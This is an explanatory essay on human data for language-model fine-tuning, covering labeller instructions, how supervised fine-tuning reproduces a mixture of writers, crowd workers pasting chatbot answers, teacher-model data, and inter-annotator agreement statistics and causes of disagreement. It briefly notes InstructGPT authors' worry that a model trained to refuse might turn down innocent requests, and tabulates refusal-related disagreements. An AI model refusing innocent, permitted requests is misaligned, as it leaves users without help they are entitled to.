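The InstructGPT team trained new labellers, gave them detailed written instructions and answered questions in a shared chat room. Labellers had to work out what the user wanted, including things left unsaid, and skip any prompt whose purpose was very unclear. All 19 labellers who answered a survey said they understood what they were supposed to do.

The instructions kept changing. At first, labellers had to say whether an answer was "potentially harmful". The team dropped this question because it required too much guesswork about how someone might use the text. Labellers instead answered narrower questions, such as whether a reply denigrated a protected class or would be inappropriate from a customer assistant.

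Labellers' priorities also changed. They put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when producing training data, but put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. If a user asked for an advert saying that a herbal tea cures diabetes, a labeller would favour a lively advert under the training rule, but should prefer a reply that leaves out the false claim under the evaluation rule. The evaluation rule made an exception for answers that were much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, but not on high-stakes subjects such as medicine.

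Ouyang and colleagues wrote that the order of priorities used in evaluation reflected what they cared about. To use it in training, they would have had to decide when the model should refuse, and they worried that a model trained to refuse might also turn down innocent requests. The model was therefore trained and evaluated by different standards. Anyone who reuses old demonstrations should find out which instructions the writers had, and a team collecting new ones should store the version of the instructions with each answer.

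Some instructions to labellers cover sources as well as style. Tom's Guide's *Claude AI training leak reveals trusted and banned websites* describes a leaked spreadsheet, reportedly from the data-labelling firm Surge AI, that listed websites for workers to use or avoid when helping to train Claude.

### What fine-tuning does with writers who differ

Even with good instructions, two writers will answer the same prompt differently. Suppose that 70% of writers answer simple factual questions in a few words and 30% add a paragraph of background, and that nothing in the prompts shows which kind of writer will get them. Let $q$ be the probability that the model gives a brief answer. Leaving aside differences of wording within each style, the average SFT loss is

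$$L(q) = -\big[\,0.7\log q + 0.3\log(1-q)\,\big]$$

This is lowest at $q = 0.7$, where it equals 0.61. A model that always answered briefly would have an infinite loss, because it would give the long demonstrations a probability of zero. The same holds for any mixture. If $p$ is the distribution of answers that people write and $q$ is the model's distribution, the loss (called cross-entropy) splits into two parts:

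$$-\sum_y p(y)\log q(y) = H(p) + D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, q)$$

The entropy $H(p)$ measures how varied the writers are and doesn't depend on the model. The second part measures how far the model's distribution is from theirs, and it reaches zero only when the two are identical. The best-fitting model therefore answers briefly 70% of the time and at length 30% of the time.

A language model trained on both brief and long answers learns to produce both, rather than answers of medium length. If 70% of the answers have 20 words and the rest have 200, a model trained to predict the length as a number, with squared error, would predict the average, 74 words. But no writer produced a 74-word answer, so any probability a language model gives to such answers is taken from the answers people did write, which raises the loss.

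The two styles split at a particular token. Asked for the capital of Australia, both kinds of writer might begin with "Canberra." The model then gives a 70% probability to ending the answer there and 30% to continuing. A developer can hide the less common style by lowering the temperature setting, which makes likely tokens likelier, but the model has still learned both styles. At a temperature of 0.5, the long answer's share falls from 30% to about 16%, and at 0 it disappears.

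If writers receive different kinds of prompts, the model can learn to associate a writer's habits with a type of question. For example, if the long-winded writers get all the health questions, the model learns to answer health questions at length. Assigning prompts to writers at random within each category prevents this.

If 5% of the demonstrations are careless in ways the prompt doesn't predict, the best-fitting model gives a careless answer 5% of the time. A user who makes ten separate requests has a 40% chance of getting at least one careless answer. A real model only approximates the best fit, because its training data is limited and pretraining also shapes its answers, but more demonstrations from the same writers will not remove the careless share.

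### Reviewing work and replacing writers

Careless answers are easier to reduce if a few people wrote most of them. Suppose one writer produced 10% of a dataset, and 40% of that writer's answers are careless, compared with 2% of everyone else's. Then 5.8% of the whole dataset is careless, and removing that writer's work lowers the rate to 2%. The team can only do this if it recorded who wrote each answer.

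If a reviewer reads 20 of a writer's answers and rejects three, the true share of bad answers could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 38%, so it is fairer to read more of that writer's work before deciding. It also helps to give some prompts to several writers, because the reviewer can then compare the length and tone of their answers. Replacing a writer won't help if the differences come from gaps in the instructions.

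*REALM* (2026) proposes a way to learn from work of uneven quality instead of discarding it. The method replaces the usual cross-entropy loss with a mixture that accounts for each annotator's expertise. It requires knowing which annotator did each piece of work, but no extra labels.

### Answers that labellers paste from a chatbot

Since ChatGPT appeared, labellers have also been able to finish writing tasks by pasting in a chatbot's answer. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023) tested how common this was on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), an online marketplace for small tasks. Workers were paid a dollar each to summarise abstracts of medical papers, and 46 summaries were collected. To detect model use, the researchers trained a classifier on human summaries from before ChatGPT and 320 summaries ChatGPT wrote from the same instructions.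 It classified about 99% of test texts correctly. GPTZero, a general-purpose detector, recognised only six of ten ChatGPT summaries.

In *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) repeated the task on Prolific, a platform aimed at researchers. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) surveyed people on both platforms about drones and privacy, and recorded what participants copied and pasted. They flagged anyone who both copied the survey's text and pasted in text from elsewhere, who pasted at least once per open-ended question, or who admitted to using a model.

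| Study | Platform and date | Answers or people | Estimated model use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veselovsky and colleagues | MTurk, June 2023 | 46 | 33–46% |
| Veselovsky and colleagues | Prolific, July 2023 | 168 | 33–35% |
| Xu and Malkin | Prolific, July–August 2025 | 50 | 8% |
| Xu and Malkin | MTurk, July–August 2025 | 49 | 84% |

The two Prolific figures come from different tasks and detection methods, so they don't show that model use fell. The latest MTurk figure may partly reflect organised fraud, since 41% of respondents there had closely related internet addresses. The studies suggest that model use depends heavily on where a developer recruits, but none of them covers screened contractors who write demonstrations for a living.

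Rules against using models reduce their use somewhat. In an experiment with 720 Prolific workers, Veselovsky's team estimated model use at 28% with no restrictions and 24% after directly asking workers not to use one. The estimate fell to 16% when the team also showed the source text as an image, which made it harder to copy. Only 11 of the 31 workers caught by the strictest checks later admitted to using a model.

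Blocking copy and paste can backfire. When Xu and Malkin blocked it on MTurk, they estimated that at least 27.5% of respondents might still have used a model, and 29% gave useless answers such as "yes" to open questions. Blocking also removes the record of what respondents paste, which is one of the best clues that they used a model.

Speed is a poor clue to whether a crowd worker used a language model. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, of whom 100 had collected written answers from crowd workers. Of these, 44 had noticed model use, and 28 of the 44 listed unusually fast work as a sign. But the people Xu and Malkin suspected of using models took longer than the others, with a median of about 10 minutes against 6, although that difference could be chance. An odd question worked better. When asked for the shape of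 a red ball, 80% of the suspected model users described it as a sphere or spherical, while most other people said "round" or "circle".

No clue proves that someone used a model, since a person who drafts answers in a word processor also pastes them. Xu and Malkin had no way to confirm who had used one. Of the 44 researchers who had noticed model use, 17 had rejected submissions and 17 had blocked workers, so honest people may have lost pay. To check demonstrations, a developer could combine a record of keystrokes and pastes, a classifier trained on chatbot answers to the same prompts, and a check for suspiciously similar answers from different writers.

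Answers pasted from a chatbot aren't always worse than human ones. In the 2023 Prolific experiment, the summaries that the classifier attributed to a model kept 40% of the essential keywords, compared with 31% for the human ones, though they were also more alike. The main drawback for the developer is that it pays a person's wage for text it could have generated itself, and the text comes from a model it didn't choose and may not be able to identify. If 30% of the demonstrations come from a chatbot, a model that learns to imitate the mix of writers will answer like that chatbot about 30% of the time.

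### Meta's move from demonstrations to comparisons

*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on a family of open chat models, describes how the models' developers shifted effort from demonstrations to comparisons. They began with public instruction data, then set aside millions of those examples in favour of demonstrations from their own suppliers, for which labellers wrote both the prompt and the answer. They stopped after collecting 27,540 of these demonstrations and eventually collected about 1.4 million comparisons, roughly 50 for every demonstration.

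The report gives varying amounts of evidence for its claims about human writing. It states that the smaller, better dataset "notably improved" results, which fits the LIMA findings, but gives no scores. It also states that data from different suppliers led to markedly different models, but doesn't name the suppliers or give the size of the effect. The advice to check a supplier's work is sensible anyway, but a buyer can't work out from these statements how much a better supplier is worth.

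The developers also compared 180 human-written answers with answers from the fine-tuned model, and found the model's "often competitive". They don't report how often, or whether the people comparing them knew which answers were human-written. Still, one would expect this result if fine-tuning reproduces the range of its writers' answers, because the model's answers should then be about as good as a typical writer's.

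The report describes the same effect of mixed writers as the formula above. Even skilled labellers vary, and a model trained on their answers also learns the "tail-end of poorly executed annotation". Its developers argue that comparisons fix this because the reward model quickly learns to give bad answers low scores. The mathematics supports them. Under the RLHF objective from the InstructGPT procedure, the best possible assistant gives each answer a probability of

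$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Suppose the fine-tuned model gives careless answers 5% of the time, and the reward model scores them 0.1 points lower than careful ones. With $\beta$ at 0.02, the optimal policy makes careless answers 148 times less likely relative to careful ones, which reduces them to about 1 in 2,800. Real training stops short of this optimum. If the reward model scores careless and careful answers the same, the share of careless answers does not fall.

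The report's evidence is a chart showing that the worst answers become rarer in successive versions of the model. But the chart measures answers by their reward scores, which training was designed to raise, so it isn't independent evidence that people would find fewer bad answers.

Its developers also argue that a model trained only on demonstrations can't write better than the best labellers, while training on comparisons lets a model find answers that no labeller would have written. This is plausible, but the report includes no test that holds other causes constant.

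### When judging is easier than writing

The case for comparisons depends on people being better at judging answers than at writing them. The Llama 2 developers point out that people who can't paint can still appreciate and criticise art. They also suggest that labellers differ less when they compare answers than when they write them, but they qualify this with "arguably" and do not measure it.

One of the demonstrations shows why judging a response is often easier than writing one. The prompt asks for a poem to help someone remember the first ten elements, with one line for each. Few people could write a good one quickly, but almost anyone with a periodic table could check that all ten elements are there in the right order and say which of two poems is easier to remember.

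Judging answers loses its advantage over writing them when checking an answer takes as much skill as producing it. To choose between two solutions to an unfamiliar maths problem, a labeller may have to solve it first. Two fluent summaries of a contract may differ only in that one gets a clause wrong, and a labeller who doesn't read the contract will probably choose on style. In these cases a quick comparison may be less useful than a demonstration by someone who knows the subject.

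Judging is also hard when both answers are about equally good or the prompt is ambiguous. The labeller is rarely the person who wrote the prompt, as Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged, so the answer a labeller prefers may not be what the user wanted. Labellers who write demonstrations have the same problem, but they can ask for clarification in the answer itself. Labellers who compare answers can only choose between those they are given, and if both are wrong, the model can't learn from the comparison what a right answer looks like.

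### Model-written answers

Once a model's answers are about as good as people's, a developer can use them as demonstrations. The Llama 2 developers had the model write several answers to each prompt, then fine-tuned it on the one with the highest reward score. People didn't write these answers, but their judgements still influenced which ones were chosen, through the reward model.

Human writing is especially expensive for some tasks. *Deep Research* (2025), a survey of AI systems that carry out long research tasks, explains that collecting experts' work step by step is costly and hard to scale, so developers either train a model on a stronger model's successful attempts or train it repeatedly on its own output. *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes fine-tuning on selected examples of successful reasoning, including some from early reinforcement learning runs. For *Motif 3* (2026),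 the developers used a preliminary model to find the decisions where failed attempts had probably gone wrong, and made training examples from those decisions.

#### Which model should write the answers

Feuer and Hegde (*WILDCHAT-50M*, 2025) studied how much it matters which model writes the training answers. They took the prompts from more than a million real conversations in WildChat and had over 50 open models answer them. They then trained copies of Llama 3.1 8B on 250,000 conversations each, using answers from a different "teacher" model for each copy. The table shows the scores for six of these teachers.

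| Teacher | Parameters | Open-ended chat (AlpacaEval) | Precise instructions (IFEval) | Academic knowledge (MMLU-Pro) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 72 billion | 41.0 | 37 | 30 |
| Jamba 1.5 Mini | 52 billion | 25.1 | 26 | 29 |
| Llama 3.3 | 70 billion | 24.9 | 34 | 31 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 21.1 | 38 | 33 |
| Qwen 2 | 7 billion | 17.3 | 29 | 30 |
| Command R+ | 104 billion | 13.4 | 28 | 32 |

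The choice of teacher changed the chat score by a factor of three but hardly affected knowledge. A teacher's size was a poor guide to the quality of the model it produced. The largest teacher produced the worst chat model, and on three of the nine benchmarks the best teacher had fewer than 10 billion parameters.

The trained models copied their teachers' formatting closely. On 80 test replies, Qwen 2.5 used bold text 741 times and the model trained on its answers used it 808 times. Llama 3.3 used it 406 times and its student 331 times. Skills carried over less reliably. On six benchmarks, Feuer and Hegde found that the better of the two teachers had the better student only half the time, as chance would predict. Six benchmarks and one pair of teachers are too few to establish a general rule.

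The large differences in chat scores may therefore partly reflect style. A language model judged the chat answers, and its comments on the Qwen-trained model more often included words such as "comprehensive" and "detailed". The judge ranked the Qwen-trained model above the Llama-trained one, but ranked the original Llama 3.3 above both. In five cases, Llama 3.3 beat the Qwen-trained model where the Llama-trained model had lost, and in four of them the judge cited factual accuracy. A developer who chooses a teacher model by chat scores alone may get answers that look better but are no more accurate.

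Mixing answers from several teachers brought no benefit. The result was almost exactly what the separate teachers' results would predict, much as one would expect if a model reproduces a mixture of writers. More data from one teacher helped, and average scores mostly rose as the training set grew from 100,000 to 500,000 conversations. The gains soon levelled off for the original WildChat answers, most of which came from GPT-3.5.

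Feuer and Hegde used these results to build Re-Wild, a training set that combines about 247,000 conversations answered by Qwen 2.5 with smaller sets for knowledge and algebra. Re-Wild is about 40% of the size of the Tülu 3 set, but Llama 3.1 8B scored higher on average over nine benchmarks when trained on Re-Wild than when trained on Tülu 3. The tests didn't include coding or specialised work such as legal reasoning.

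#### What model-written answers leave out

The clearest loss from training on one model's answers instead of human ones is variety. Feuer and Hegde found that different models gave unusually similar answers to the same prompt, even when the models came from different companies. They had no human answers to the same prompts for comparison, but people who summarise the same text are known to choose different points and words. Using one model's answers avoids the most careless human writing, but it also removes unusual answers that some users would have preferred.

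A teacher model also passes on its mistakes. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026) points out that a developer using model-written data has to check the teacher for bias instead of its labellers. That can be harder, because a reviewer can ask a labeller why an answer takes one side, but a model's explanation may not be the real reason. A large teacher's answers may also contain facts unfamiliar to a small student, which can teach the student to guess. Developers may also face legal limits, since some models' licences restrict how others may use their output.

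### Where laboratories still pay experts

OpenAI still uses both models and people to create training data. *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), OpenAI's disclosure under the EU's AI Act, lists GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 among the models that generated training data. Other models, including specialised ones, may have written examples for instruction following, reasoning, coding and safety. The summary also states that OpenAI and its suppliers worked with "experienced professionals" to create data representing real knowledge work. It doesn't give the amount of data from either source.

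This division makes sense if people are most useful where models are weak or where the relevant knowledge is rarely written down. A model can already produce a competent product description, so paying a person to write another adds little. The model is less likely to get right how a particular kind of lawyer prepares a file for a colleague, or which details an experienced doctor would leave out of a referral letter.

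The market for such work is large. According to Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026), about 30,000 people, including lawyers, doctors and cooks, work by the hour through the company Mercor to train AI models, often for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Hornstein and Weinberg report in *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI* that annualised revenue from AI training rose from $550 million to nearly $1 billion at Handshake, a rival that began as a job site for graduates.

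These figures don't measure how much experts write. Hornstein and Weinberg describe the industry's lawyers, doctors and PhD holders as people who grade models' answers, and OpenAI's phrase "create data" could cover prompts, finished documents or marking schemes. Much of the money may therefore pay for expert judgement on tasks where an untrained labeller would struggle to tell a good answer from a bad one.

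## Measuring how far labellers agree

Developers who pay for judgements need to know how often a second labeller would have made the same choice. They usually check by giving some items to two or more people and comparing the answers. Researchers summarise the results with different statistics, so published figures are often less comparable than they look. Even a carefully measured agreement rate doesn't show whether labellers make occasional slips across all items, or agree completely on some items and split evenly on others. These two patterns imply different limits on how accurate a reward model can be.

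### Four statistics

Percentage agreement is the share of items on which two labellers give the same judgement. It depends on the number of options. Two people who pick at random agree half the time with two options and a third of the time with three. Agreement of 70% with two options is as good as 60% with three, because each is 40% of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

Cohen's kappa measures this distance directly:

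$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each labeller uses each option. If two labellers each mark 90% of answers as harmless, they will agree on 82% by chance alone, so an observed agreement of 82% gives a kappa of 0.

Kappa's correction for chance can make good agreement look poor when one option is rare. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), annotators answered "yes" to one question only 11.8% of the time. Kappa was 0.411, which at that rate of "yes" answers implies about 88% agreement. Gwet's AC1, a statistic that depends less on how common each option is, was 0.846. Reporting the raw percentage of agreement next to kappa is safest.

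Plain kappa treats every disagreement as equally serious. For ratings on a scale, quadratic-weighted kappa counts each disagreement by the square of its size:

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,E_{ij}}$$

$O_{ij}$ is the share of items that the first labeller rated $i$ and the second rated $j$, and $E_{ij}$ is the share expected by chance. A gap of four points counts 16 times as much as a gap of one.

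Krippendorff's alpha is $1 - D_o/D_e$, where $D_o$ is the average disagreement between labels on the same item and $D_e$ is the average disagreement between labels drawn at random from the whole dataset. The researcher chooses how to measure disagreement, for example by squared distance on a scale. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) explains that alpha almost equals Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two labellers, when the categories are unordered and no labels are missing.

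| Statistic | Suitable for |
|---|---|
| Percentage agreement | Two options in random order, each chosen about equally often |
| Cohen's kappa | Two labellers and unordered categories |
| Quadratic-weighted kappa | Two labellers and an ordered scale |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Any number of labellers, even if each judged only some of the items |

The choice of scale can change measured agreement as much as the choice of statistic. For *Self-Instruct* (2022), two people rated a model's answers on a four-level scale, with a kappa of 0.58. Merging the levels into acceptable and unacceptable raised the kappa for the same ratings to 0.75.

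### Published figures

Most of the figures researchers quote for preference data come from a few projects. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) describes the OpenAI project that InstructGPT's method was based on. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) is Anthropic's account of an early assistant. In *Diverging Preferences* (2025), Zhang, Wang and colleagues calculated weighted kappas for two later datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2.

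| Data | Who was compared | What they judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | Training labellers | Answers to customers' prompts | 72.6% ± 1.5 |
| InstructGPT | Held-out labellers | Answers to customers' prompts | 77.3% ± 1.3 |
| Summarisation | Researchers with each other | Two summaries by the same model | 73% ± 4 |
| Summarisation | Labellers with researchers | Two summaries by the same model | 77% ± 2 |
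| Anthropic, 2022 | Researchers with crowdworkers | Two replies in a conversation | About 63% |
| MultiPref | Four labellers per pair | Five options, including a tie | Weighted kappa 0.268 |
| HelpSteer2 | Three to five labellers per pair | The difference between two 1–5 ratings | Weighted kappa 0.389 |

These agreement figures are not a sound basis for ranking the datasets by quality. If the two options are equally common, Anthropic's 63% corresponds to a plain kappa of 0.26, close to MultiPref's 0.268. But MultiPref's figure also depends on how strongly each labeller preferred an answer, while Anthropic's depends only on which answer won. Anthropic's figure also compares researchers with crowdworkers, not crowdworkers with each other. The company had chosen those crowdworkers mainly for the quality of their conversations and largely let them decide what "helpful" meant.

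The same judges agree less on harder items. In the summarisation project, researchers agreed about 65% of the time on the hardest pairs, 80% on the easiest, and about 95% on pairs they had discussed. Difficulty might also explain why InstructGPT's held-out labellers, who had passed no screening test, agreed more often than the training labellers. The held-out labellers produced no training data, so they may have compared answers from models of very different quality, which are easier to tell apart.

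Clearer instructions raise agreement too. Agreement in quality checks for *BeaverTails* (2023), a safety dataset, rose from 60–70% to 88–92% over two months while the team revised its criteria for a harmless answer.

Filtering has the largest effect on measured agreement. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) reports a weighted kappa of 0.465 for the first helpfulness ratings. It rose to 0.706 after the team clarified its guidelines, removed unreliable labellers and kept only the three closest ratings of each answer. Dropping answers on which the ratings still differed widely raised it to 0.791. The team excluded about half of all ratings. For *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), labellers also compared the answers directly, and similar filtering raised the kappa for those comparisons from 0.489 to 0.878.

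One set of answers has therefore produced kappas from 0.389 to 0.878. Keeping only the three closest of up to five judgements would raise kappa even if the labellers were guessing, so the higher figures show agreement within the filtered data, not how well labellers agree in general. The same applies to the 0.890 that *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reported for a larger successor. The textbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 0.6 as the usual minimum for an acceptable kappa, and none of the unfiltered figures here for preferences between answers reaches it.

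### Two explanations of 72.6% agreement

Suppose labellers choose between two answers shown in random order and cannot declare a tie. Chance agreement is then 50%, and the 72.6% agreement among InstructGPT's training labellers gives a kappa of

$$\kappa = \frac{0.726 - 0.5}{1 - 0.5} = 0.45$$

One explanation is that every pair has a better answer, and each labeller picks it with the same probability $q$, independently of the others. Two labellers agree when both are right or both are wrong:

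$$q^2 + (1-q)^2 = 0.726 \quad\Rightarrow\quad q = 0.836$$

On this account, everyone makes a slip on about one item in six.

Another explanation is that everyone agrees on a share $u$ of the items, and the rest are toss-ups on which each labeller in effect flips a coin:

$$u + \frac{1-u}{2} = 0.726 \quad\Rightarrow\quad u = 0.452$$

Labellers would then be unanimous on 45% of items and choose at random on the other 55%.

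If labellers disagree because they make slips, the best possible reward model always picks the better answer and matches a single labeller's choices 83.6% of the time. If they disagree because 55% of items are toss-ups, the model matches the labeller on all the clear items and half of the toss-ups, or 72.6% overall. For any other pattern of independent choices with the same agreement rate, the model's maximum accuracy lies between these two figures.

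### Testing InstructGPT's reward models on new labellers

Ouyang and colleagues tested whether their reward models had learned the preferences of particular labellers. They divided the labellers into five groups with about the same amount of data, trained a reward model on four groups and tested it on the fifth, repeating this for each group with three random seeds. The models predicted 72.4% (± 0.4) of the choices of labellers they had trained on and 69.6% (± 0.9) of the choices of those left out. An appendix swaps the labels on these two figures, but the main text makes clear which is which.

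The 2.8-point gap is too large to be chance, so the models overfit slightly to their labellers. But guessing would score 50%, and about seven-eighths of the models' advantage over guessing carried over to new people.

All five groups belonged to the same team, with the same screening, instructions and chat room, so the test shows nothing about people outside the team. It also doesn't show that the team shared one taste. If a fifth of the labellers in every group liked blunt answers, a model that had learned only the majority's taste would do as well on new groups as on the groups it was trained on.

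The test also cannot show how much accuracy could have improved with better training. An accuracy of 72.4% is close to the limit if labellers disagree because the choices are toss-ups, but 11 points below it if they disagree by mistake. The comparison is rough because the accuracy and agreement figures may come from different items.

### Data that separates the explanations

Collecting several labels per item can show whether disagreement comes from slips or toss-ups, but three labels are not enough. Three labellers choosing between two options either all agree or split two to one, and the pairwise agreement rate alone determines how often each happens. At a rate of 72.6%, all three agree on 59% of items under either explanation. Four labellers can also split two to two, which happens about twice as often with toss-ups as with slips.

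An even split may mean that no labeller has a firm view, or that half firmly prefer one answer and half the other. Having the same labellers judge the item again can help distinguish these cases. The table shows what to expect in each.

| | Slips on every item | Toss-ups on 55% of items | Two firm camps on 55% of items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two labellers agree | 72.6% | 72.6% | 72.6% |
| Three labellers all agree | 59% | 59% | 59% |
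| Four labellers split two to two | 11% | 21% | 21% |
| A labeller repeats an earlier choice | 72.6% | 72.6% | 100% |
| Best accuracy, labeller unknown | 83.6% | 72.6% | 72.6% |
| Best accuracy, labeller known | 83.6% | 72.6% | 100% |

A developer needs data on both repeat rates and splits, because slips and toss-ups give the same repeat rate, and toss-ups and camps give the same splits. A modest amount of data is enough. If four people each judged the same 200 items, slips would produce about 23 even splits on average, and toss-ups or camps about 41, a difference that random variation would rarely obscure.

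Few projects collect the repeated labels needed to measure agreement. In the summarisation project, most comparisons had one label, although 10–20% of each labeller's items came from a shared pool. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues point out in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) that the most widely used preference datasets rarely have the same person judge the same answer twice. Repeat judgements need care because people may remember their first choice. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants returned after three days and could not see their earlier choices.

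*Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) proposes a way to check a labeller's consistency without a second session. If a labeller prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, at least one of those choices is unreliable. This works only if the labeller compares each pair separately. InstructGPT's labellers ranked all the answers to a prompt together, and a ranking cannot contain such a loop.

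None of these checks shows that labellers are judging what the developer wants. As Ghafouri and colleagues note, someone who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will look perfectly consistent. A whole panel can have the same problem. In *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026), two panels rated the same items, and each panel's average ratings were reliable (0.79 and 0.83, where 1 is perfect), but an automatic judge agreed strongly with one panel and showed no correlation with the other. A developer has to ask labellers how they understand a criterion in order to find out.

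### Ties, answer order and small samples

The treatment of ties can change an agreement rate by several points. Suppose the toss-up explanation is right and labellers call half of the toss-ups ties. If the developer drops the ties, agreement rises from 72.6% to 81%, although nobody's judgement has improved. The summarisation researchers excluded comparisons on which either person was indifferent. InstructGPT's labellers could also declare ties, so the calculation above simplifies their task. The HelpSteer2 team allowed no ties, to make labellers look harder for small differences, which probably led to more random choices.

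A scale without a tie also complicates weighted kappa. In HelpSteer2's direct comparisons, labellers could call either answer "slightly better", "better" or "much better". Two labellers who call the same answer "much better" and "slightly better" are at least as far apart on this scale as two who call opposite answers "slightly better", though only the second pair disagree about the winner. If training will use only the winner, the developer should also measure agreement on the winner alone.

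Labellers may also favour an answer because of its position. In the HelpSteer2 comparisons, the second answer won 41.6% of the time and the first 36.5%. Wang and colleagues suggest that stronger models may have supplied the second answer more often, or that labellers remembered it better. A preference this small raises chance agreement only from 50% to about 50.2%. A strong one would make the measurement useless, because two labellers who always picked the second answer would agree every time without reading anything. Showing the answers in opposite orders to different labellers exposes this bias, since those two would then never agree.

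Many agreement figures rest on too few items. If two labellers agree on 73 of 100 comparisons, the true rate could plausibly be from 64% to 82%, which means a kappa from 0.29 to 0.63. Reducing the margin of error to 1.5 points takes about 3,400 independent comparisons. Comparisons taken from one ranking provide less information, because a single misreading of the prompt can affect all of them. Anthropic's 63% agreement figure came from about 320 examples, which gives a margin of about 5 points, and its researchers suspected that the sample was unrepresentative.

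Checks on repeated items tend to be even smaller. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) measured each person's consistency on five repeated questions. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two answers were, and when they rated them again later, they gave exactly the same overall rating in 16 of 24 cases. The researchers took this and two similar results as a sign of high stability, but 16 out of 24 is consistent with a true rate anywhere from 47% to 82%.

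## Why labellers disagree, and on which prompts

How a developer should handle a disagreement depends on its cause. A second look can settle the matter if one labeller overlooked a false statement, but more checking won't help if one likes short answers and the other likes long ones.

### Ten causes of diverging preferences

Zhang and colleagues studied the individual votes behind MultiPref and HelpSteer2, whose publishers had previously released only the combined labels. In MultiPref, four labellers compared each pair of answers and said whether the one they preferred was slightly or significantly better. HelpSteer2's labellers scored each answer separately, so the researchers treated a one-point gap as a slight preference and a larger gap as a significant one.

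A pair counted as diverging if labellers preferred different answers and at least one did so by more than a slight margin. This was true of 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Labellers had significant preferences on both sides in 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs.

The 39% figure alone doesn't show that people have different tastes. If labellers all had the same taste but each mislabelled one item in six, as in the earlier calculation, at least one of four would dissent on about half of all pairs. The researchers read 100 random diverging pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes of disagreement. Three of the researchers then applied the list to 50 new pairs from each dataset.

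| Cause | Example of a divided pair | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified request | Asked to pretend to be a database server, one answer describes the server and the other imitates its command prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Verbosity | 356 words or 53 on whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift | 38% | 44% |
| Format | Two styles of hot pot compared feature by feature, or under a heading for each city | 20% | 32% |
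| Aesthetic taste | Two recipes for refried beans in the style of "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | Explanations of Schrödinger's cat with more or less physics | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal for safety | One answer lists ways to discipline a pet physically, and the other rejects the idea | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | One answer calls a garbled sum impossible, and the other guesses what it means | 4% | 4% |
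| Complying or refusing | Ideas for a video game about overthrowing the US government, or a refusal | 5% | 4% |
| Two kinds of refusal | Two ways of challenging a loaded question about an ethnic group | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | A wrong method for a problem in number theory | 14% | 24% |

Each column adds up to about 160% because a pair can have several causes. The refusal categories overlap because two of them describe the reason for a refusal and two describe what the labellers were comparing. The researchers agreed moderately with each other on the exact set of causes, with kappas of 0.59 and 0.58. They coded at most 150 pairs per dataset, so the larger shares are uncertain by at least 8 points either way.

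Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences, not mistakes. They estimate that factors such as verbosity, complexity and unclear prompts influence more than 75% of disagreements. Labellers often disagree about how long an answer should be, even though earlier work found that they favour longer answers on average.

The figures are better evidence of how the answers differed than of why labellers chose them. The researchers coded only pairs that labellers disagreed on, so length might explain little of the disagreement if 38% of the agreed pairs also differed noticeably in length. Coding a sample of agreed pairs would test this. The share for errors may also be too low, because researchers can miss the same subtle mistakes as labellers.

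The mix of prompts affects which causes of disagreement appear. Disagreements over which of two refusals was better made up a fifth of the MultiPref sample and none of the HelpSteer2 sample. MultiPref includes prompts from an Anthropic dataset on harmlessness, and these prompts produce more refusals.

Zhang and colleagues also looked for divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark built from real requests. They trained a model to predict the spread of labellers' scores for an answer, then applied it to answers from five leading chat models. Of the 50 prompts with the highest predicted spread, 21 involved a choice between complying and refusing, and 8 were underspecified. No labellers voted on these prompts, and in earlier tests the prediction model was only moderately good at recognising pairs of answers on which labellers disagreed, so it is more useful for finding prompts to review than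 for estimating how common each problem is.

### Open-ended prompts judged by 25 people

When only four people label a pair of responses, they can all agree by chance even if people in general are evenly split. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 25 judgements per item for Infinity-Chat, the dataset in *Artificial Hivemind*. They began with 37,426 English prompts from WildChat and used GPT-4o to separate those with many reasonable answers from those with one. This gave 26,070 open-ended prompts and 8,817 closed ones.

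| Category of open-ended prompt | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Creative content | 58.0% | A joke about electric vehicles |
| Analysis and interpretation | 22.6% | How algorithm-driven content affects public debate |
| Brainstorming | 15.2% | A smartwatch feature for elderly people |
| Abstract questions | 10.0% | Whether honey is magical |
| Philosophical questions | 3.5% | Whether it is impossible to know everything |
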